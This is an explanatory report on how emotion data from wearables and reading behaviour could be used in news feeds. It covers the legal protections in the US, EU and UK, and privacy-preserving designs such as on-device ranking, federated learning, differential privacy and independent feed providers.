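- Colorado's 2024 law covers the central and peripheral nervous systems, but only if the data are for identifying people.
- California also covers both systems but excludes anything inferred from non-neural information, which probably rules out a mood estimated from a pulse.
- Montana excludes the physical after-effects of nerve activity, such as changes in breathing and pupil size.
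- Connecticut covers only the central nervous system.

Lawmakers in these states wrote the neural provisions mainly with brain-signal headbands in mind. The provisions mostly don't cover watches that record a pulse, which are far more common, although other privacy rules may apply.

The United States has no federal law like the EU's restricting the use of personal data to target political adverts. The FTC's powers concern commerce, so it could act if a company lied about selling profiles to a campaign, much as it acted over Cambridge Analytica's quiz. It could not act simply because the campaign's adverts exploited fear.

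### The UK regulator and UNESCO

The UK kept most of the GDPR when it left the EU but has no equivalent of the AI Act. In October 2022 its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, warned organisations to assess the risks before using emotion analysis, including analysis of heartbeats, skin moisture, gaze and facial expressions. The deputy commissioner, Stephen Bonner, said such systems "may not work yet, or indeed ever". The regulator was worried about discrimination as well as privacy, because a system that misreads some groups more often than others will treat them worse.

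Despite this warning, the hypothetical app could operate in the UK with explicit consent, a proper risk assessment and honest claims about its accuracy. The regulator's guidance on inferences is also somewhat narrower than the European court's approach. Under the guidance, an educated guess about someone's health counts as sensitive data only if the company uses it to treat that person differently, as a wellbeing feed does.

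In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. Under it, governments should protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, and guard against commercial manipulation. It covers brain recordings and other data that can reveal a mental state, such as eye movements, and in this respect it fits the app better than the American neural laws do. But it is not binding, so a reader could not use it to make the newspaper delete a profile.

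### Where the protection runs out

#### Consent obtained for wellbeing

The newspaper can legally ask readers for separate consent to adverts. The app's record shows when a reader is most agreeable, and more people may accept if the request appears just after a soothing story at 11 pm. A regulator could argue that such consent was not freely given, and the Digital Fairness Act's ban on manipulative interfaces might strengthen that argument. No current rule specifically forbids companies from timing consent requests by a reader's mood.

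#### Proof of harm

The AI Act and American unfairness law both depend on harm, and mood-based advertising would mostly do small harms to many people. In the earlier example, a crude mood detector raised the purchase rate from 1.06% to 1.10%, so about 106 of every 110 buyers would have bought anyway. A borrower who blamed a ruinous loan on the ad's timing would therefore have a less than 4% chance of being right, even though the lender made thousands of extra sales. The company could measure the total effect with an experiment, but an individual customer could not.

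European data protection law avoids part of this difficulty because using health data without a valid exception is illegal even if nobody can show damage. Although the ban on manipulation sounds more relevant, data protection law is therefore a more practical tool against the app.

#### Inference without a label

A company could estimate readers' moods without a watch, from their reading behaviour alone, using a model trained on volunteers who wore sensors. If those estimates use no biometric data, the duty to disclose emotion recognition does not apply. The GDPR still requires the company to describe its profiling, but readers may see only a line about "personalising your experience".

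Software could also respond to emotions without labeling them. The recommender in an earlier example was rewarded for a low pulse, and nothing in it represented fear or calm. Its owner could claim that the software measures a physical state, like a fitness tracker, and infers no emotion. That claim would be weak if the company advertised the app as a way to feel calmer, because the Act's definition depends on the system's purpose. It would be stronger if the company ran an ordinary feed that used pulse as one of hundreds of inputs and promised only "better recommendations".

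#### Enforcement

Several authorities would share responsibility for the app. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, national market surveillance authorities enforce the duty to disclose emotion recognition, and the EU's AI Office is responsible for some systems. Data protection authorities deal with the pulse data and the profile, and consumer authorities with the mattress advert. Each could investigate its own part and find nothing very serious. The Digital Fairness Act and an accompanying proposal would let the Commission investigate some infringements across the EU and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

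Under the AI Act, a company can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover for a banned AI practice, and up to €15 million or 3% for failing to tell people that it uses emotion recognition. The limit is the higher of the two figures for most companies, but the lower for small and medium-sized ones. A publisher with a turnover of €20 million would therefore risk at most €600,000 under the Act for hiding its mood software.

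The law can be enforced only if somebody notices how the emotion data is being used. A newspaper reader who sees a loan advert on a bad evening has no reason to suspect that a pulse reading triggered it, and so no reason to complain. The evidence would be in the newspaper's logs, which a regulator can demand but is unlikely to ask for without a complaint, a leak or an audit.

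## Designs that limit reuse of the data

Designers can limit the information that each party receives. This can prevent some misuse that regulators would struggle to detect, because a company cannot sell, lose or misuse a record it never received.

| Design | What the feed's owner receives | What others receive |
|---|---|---|
| Server estimates mood | Pulse readings, mood estimates and reading history | Whatever the owner sells or shares |
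| Reader chooses a mood | The choice and its time | Suppliers that store or process the choice may see it |
| Phone estimates mood and requests matching articles | The list of requested articles | Whatever the owner shares from that list |
| Phone estimates mood and downloads the same bundle as every other phone | The fact that somebody uses the app | Nothing about mood |
| Phones train a shared model | Changes to the model, ideally already combined | Whoever gets the model can use it |
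| Independent provider ranks the feed | The account, the time and sometimes likes | The platform sees the recommended posts |

### Asking readers

On the news site Moodscroll, readers pick a mood to see matching stories. Its maker explains on Product Hunt that "Focused" brings up serious stories, "Mellow" brings up feel-good ones, and "Tuned In" brings up audio and video. These choices describe what people want to read more than how they feel, since someone who picks "Mellow" could be cheerful or exhausted. This makes the choices less useful both for helping readers and for advertising to them.

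With so few categories, a site could send all the lists to every visitor and let the browser display the chosen one, so its server would never receive the choice. If the server does receive the choices, they form a record of the visitor's moods. The news app Cinnamon openly keeps such a record. According to its *Privacy Policy* (2025), Cinnamon collects readers' emotional states and private reflections, tracks their mood over time and shows the results only to them. It says it does not sell personal data but may share limited information with suppliers, including an AI company. It promises to keep data only as long as necessary, but does not specify how long that is.

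Asking readers how they feel prevents secret inference, because they know what they have disclosed and can decline to answer, but it does not prevent resale of their answers. *Moodscroll Curates News Based on Your Mood and Preferences* (Smith, 2026) lists advertising among the industries that could use emotional context. Small publishers still have a good reason to ask, because asking costs far less than using a sensor and avoids most of the legal duties on emotion recognition.

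### Dials for kinds of content

Content controls let people change what they see without saying how they feel. Meta's *User Control* (2026) lists several, including a filter for chosen words, limits on political or sensitive posts and a 30-day pause on suggested posts. Someone who filters out "cancer" may be ill, bereaved or just tired of the subject, and the filter alone doesn't reveal which. NDTV reports that people on Threads, Meta's text-based network, can privately ask to see less of a topic for one, three or seven days, for instance to avoid stressful news in a hectic week. Such a request gives them some relief but also lets Meta infer when they are under stress.

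Instagram's version starts with a list of topics that the software has inferred from a person's activity, according to Social Media Today, so users correct an existing profile instead of replacing it. Instagram plans to add "moods, vibes, or content types". EMARKETER's *Instagram's Your Algorithm gives users more feed control, raising stakes for advertisers* says such controls could increase engagement and give marketers deeper insight into what people want. Meta therefore has a commercial reason to offer these controls but little reason to delete the settings users choose.

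Controls that let people adjust their recommendations can work, at least while people keep using them. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran simulated TikTok accounts that had watched a lot of cooking videos. Cooking videos then made up 30.5% of what TikTok showed to accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not Interested", a button hidden in the share menu or behind a long press. When some accounts started watching their old topic again, it came back strongly for those that had only skipped videos in all five cooking tests, four of five fitness tests and two of five sports betting tests. It returned less often for accounts that had used the button.

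People also forget that controls exist. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested a browser extension for YouTube Shorts with 15 people over ten days. Participants who got prompts while browsing refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times for those who had to remember on their own. Videos that people wanted to see made up 49.3% of the feed with prompts and 20.3% without. But the extension decides when to prompt by monitoring what people watch and dislike, which gives up part of the privacy advantage of asking people for their preferences.

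### Helping people say what they want

Many people struggle to describe a good feed. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, 400 people wrote a description of the feed they wanted. Half then answered questions from a language model about the feed's purpose, its topics and the qualities of a good post. The rest got written guidance and revised the description themselves. Software built one feed of Bluesky posts from each person's first description and another from their second, and the person compared the two.

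After the interview, 48% preferred the new feed, 29% preferred the one from their original description and 23% had no preference. Written guidance made no significant difference. The interview cut the share of posts people disliked from 28% to 22%, though some found the new feed repetitive because they had specified too much.

A better description of the news a reader wants also reveals more about the reader. When one participant asked for news about "my community", the interviewer asked where that was and learned that it was north-east Ohio. A description of which stories keep someone awake would reveal much more than a pulse reading, and would be safest stored on the reader's own device.

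### Ranking on the phone

A phone can take pulse readings from a watch, estimate the wearer's mood and rank articles without sending out the readings or the estimate. The emotion filter by Rochi and colleagues already runs entirely on a phone. The regulator by Henry and colleagues could too, because it needs only a record of what the person has recently opened.

The phone still has to fetch the articles, and the request can give the mood away. Suppose a reader is anxious on one evening in five. The phone requests a calming selection on 80% of those evenings and on 10% of the others. When the publisher's server gets such a request, the probability that the reader is anxious is:

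0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.67

The server's estimate has gone from 20% to 67% without a single pulse reading.

Firefox makes it harder to link readers to their interests when it personalizes the news stories on its New Tab page. According to Mozilla's *Control Firefox New Tab personalization*, the browser learns interests on the reader's device and sends out only a coarse summary with random noise. The request travels over Oblivious HTTP, through a relay that hides the device's network address from the server and cannot read the request itself. If the relay and the server shared their records, they could match requests to addresses. Mozilla also had to send requests for the stories' pictures this way, since a picture can identify the story. The system handles topics, but the same method could be used for data about moods.

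An app reveals less about a reader's mood if it sends every phone the same mix of articles and ranks them on the phone. For example, it might download 100 articles each morning, 20 of them calming. The request is the same whatever the reader's mood, so it doesn't reveal that mood to the server. The download must include the full articles and any comments, because fetching them when the reader taps a headline would show the server which articles the reader opened. Downloads should also happen at a fixed time, since a request triggered by opening the app at 3 am would reveal that the reader is awake.

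The main drawbacks are that the bundle uses more data and offers less choice. At 200 kilobytes each, its 100 articles take 20 megabytes, but someone who reads ten of them uses only 2 megabytes. A hundred short videos of 5 megabytes each would take 500 megabytes. A reader who wants 30 calming articles runs out after 20, and one who mainly enjoys articles about beekeeping may find none.

If the reader's device ranks a fixed bundle of articles, the publisher can't build a profile of the reader to sell. A browser or phone maker that competes on privacy has a reason to offer this design, but a publisher that relies on income from targeted adverts usually doesn't. The publisher would also lose the reading data it uses to improve its feed.

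### Learning from many phones without collecting their data

Federated learning recovers some of that lost information. The company sends a model to many phones, each phone trains it on its owner's data, and the phones return only the changes to the model. If three phones return changes of +0.4, −0.1 and +0.3 to the weight for gardening stories, the server adds the average, 0.2, to that weight.

The pulse readings stay on the phones, but the changes a phone sends to the server can still reveal something about its owner. A sharp drop in the weight it gives stories about cancer, for example, might expose the owner's worries. Cryptography can hide the individual changes so that the server can read only their total. Mozilla's *Data Collection* describes a related method that Firefox uses to count things such as how many people visit a faulty web page, without revealing any one person's data.

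Federated learning does not restrict what the company does with the finished model. The company could use it to estimate the moods of people who never wore a sensor, then use those estimates to decide when to show them adverts.

### Adding noise, and limiting how often

Differential privacy uses random noise to limit what a result can reveal about one person. Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it, D and D′ two sets of data that differ only in one person's information, and S any set of possible results. M is differentially private at level ε if, for every choice of D, D′ and S:

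P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

If ε is 0, each result is as likely with one set of data as with the other, so the results reveal nothing about that person. A larger ε allows the probabilities to differ more, which weakens the protection.

Suppose a company asks each phone whether its owner was anxious tonight, and the phone gives the true answer 75% of the time and the opposite answer 25% of the time. An anxious reader's phone is three times as likely to answer yes as a calm reader's, so e^ε is 3 and ε is about 1.1. If one reader in five is anxious, a yes raises the server's estimate for that reader from 20% to only 43%. But with 10,000 phones, about 35% will answer yes, and the company can work back to the true share:

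(0.35 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.20

The typical error is about 1 percentage point. With 500 phones it would be about 4, so the method suits large companies better than small publishers. Firefox similarly rounds each interest score to a coarse level and then randomises it, according to its code on Searchfox.

Noise that hides a single answer does little to protect a reader whose phone answers the same question many times. Suppose the question is whether crime stories upset the reader, which changes slowly, and the phone sends an answer on 100 evenings with fresh noise each time. About 75 of the answers would be yes if the stories upset the reader, and about 25 if they don't. The server could almost always tell which is the case, because the noise averages out just as sensor errors do. The ε values of the 100 answers also add up to about 110, and e¹¹⁰ is so large that the inequality no longer guarantees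 any meaningful privacy.

A privacy budget caps the total privacy loss across a reader's answers. If a budget of 1.1 has to cover all 100 answers, the phone can send the true answer only 50.3% of the time. The two readers would then average about 50.3 and 49.7 yeses, too close to tell apart. The phone could instead use the whole budget on one answer and withhold the other 99. A company that wants up-to-date mood data will be tempted to renew the budget, but monthly renewals of 1.1 add up to about 13 in a year. A set of answers could then be up to 3¹², or about 530,000, times as likely from one reader as from another.

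Companies could also pool answers obtained under separate budgets. Big Bird, a 2026 system for measuring the effects of adverts, adds a shared budget on the device, according to Columbia University. The system ties use of this budget to real user actions, so a company can't use it up by setting up fake sites.

Differential privacy doesn't prevent the misuse of facts about groups, such as Facebook's aggregated research on young people's insecurities.

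### Deleting the history

Some mood-balancing software needs very little history. In the regulator by Henry and colleagues, with a half-life of four hours, the load from an article falls to 1/64 of its original size within a day. The app needn't keep a list of articles, only the current total and the time it was last updated. Each time the reader opens a negative article, the app can reduce the old total according to the time elapsed and add the new load.

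Deleting emotion data quickly leaves little for a thief, data broker or bankruptcy court to obtain. It doesn't prevent the system's owner from exploiting a reader's mood before the data is deleted, or remove what a model has already learned from it. It also makes the feed less personal, because learning which topics upset a particular reader can take months of data.

A company that fears a data breach has a reason to delete its data. Its investors may want to keep the data, because the company can still sell it if the business fails, as in the Character.AI auction.

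### Keeping moods away from adverts

An app can use emotion data to manipulate a user even if the data stays on the phone. For example, it could download ten adverts and show the one for a loan when the user's pulse rises. The pulse reading would never leave the phone, but if the user clicked, the lender would learn that this was a good moment to show the advert.

The advertising software therefore must not have access to the mood estimate or to anything the app selects with it. Firefox shows why this is difficult. According to Mozilla (2025), its stories come from a privacy-protecting system, but the browser also chooses adverts based on the New Tab content a reader sees, unless they turn sponsored content off. In a calming feed, the same rule would place adverts for sleeping aids beside soothing stories, where anxious readers would see them. Choosing adverts at random before the phone ranks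 the articles would prevent the mood estimate from affecting which adverts appear.

Publishers would lose the extra money that mood-matched adverts bring in. Graze sells adverts in independently run Bluesky feeds, and MediaPost reports that its advertisers choose feeds instead of using personal data. Graze says in its newsletter that its own spending went three times further on Bluesky than it would have elsewhere, with "zero personalization or targeting", but it was promoting its own service. Even without personal data, the subject of a feed for people who can't sleep would reveal something about its audience. Publishers funded by subscriptions can afford strict separation more easily.

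### Audits with simulated readers

An outside auditor could check that separation by comparing what the feed shows two simulated readers who differ only in mood. Most of the method comes from the TikTok study, in which Kaplan and colleagues recorded an account's network traffic and replayed it from new accounts. TikTok treated the new accounts as if they had the same viewing history. The auditor could give two such copies different simulated pulses, one calm and one racing, and compare how many loan adverts each receives.

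Suppose loan adverts make up 5% of the items shown to the calm account and 10% of those shown to the anxious one. After 200 items each, the counts would be about 10 and 20, a difference that narrowly misses significance at the usual 5% level. After 400 items each, they would be about 20 and 40, a difference that is significant at the stricter 1% level Kaplan and colleagues used.

An audit like this could expose mood-based adverts or a feed that frightens anxious readers. It could not detect a private sale of profiles, and a company that recognised the test accounts could treat them differently. Researchers and regulators have the most reason to run audits, but platforms often make them hard. For example, Kaplan and colleagues had to get around TikTok's encryption and reproduce its security codes. A publisher that has separated its adverts from its mood data could invite auditors to confirm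 it, because readers have no other good way to check.

### Independent feed providers

Bluesky users can choose a feed run by someone else instead of the company's own ranking. According to AT Protocol's *Custom Feeds*, Bluesky's server sends the feed provider a request signed with the user's key, the provider returns a list of posts, and Bluesky fills in their contents. The provider therefore learns which account made the request and when, and Bluesky sees the list it returns. The provider can also choose to receive likes, reposts and other interactions.

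One such feed, For You, serves about 72,000 people from a gaming computer in its creator's living room, as Willison (2026) reports. It bases its recommendations on likes. A calming feed could run just as cheaply, and readers who suspected it of favouring a sponsor could switch to another. Being able to switch weakens a platform's power to steer everyone's mood, but it does not stop a provider from keeping profiles of its readers. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026) warns that sharing users' data with more developers creates new privacy and security risks. A provider could avoid most of these risks by sending everyone the same list and letting each reader's phone do the final ranking.

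Hobbyists and small companies have reasons to build such feeds, but they need a platform that gives them access. Bonsai, a research tool for building one's own feed, works only on open networks such as Bluesky and Mastodon, according to Princeton University's *What happens when social media users take back control?*. Large platforms have little to gain from giving up control of a ranking that also determines where their adverts appear. Lawmakers may push them towards openness. Utah Code's *Utah Digital Choice Act* (2025), in effect since July 2026, covers open protocols for moving people's data between social networks.
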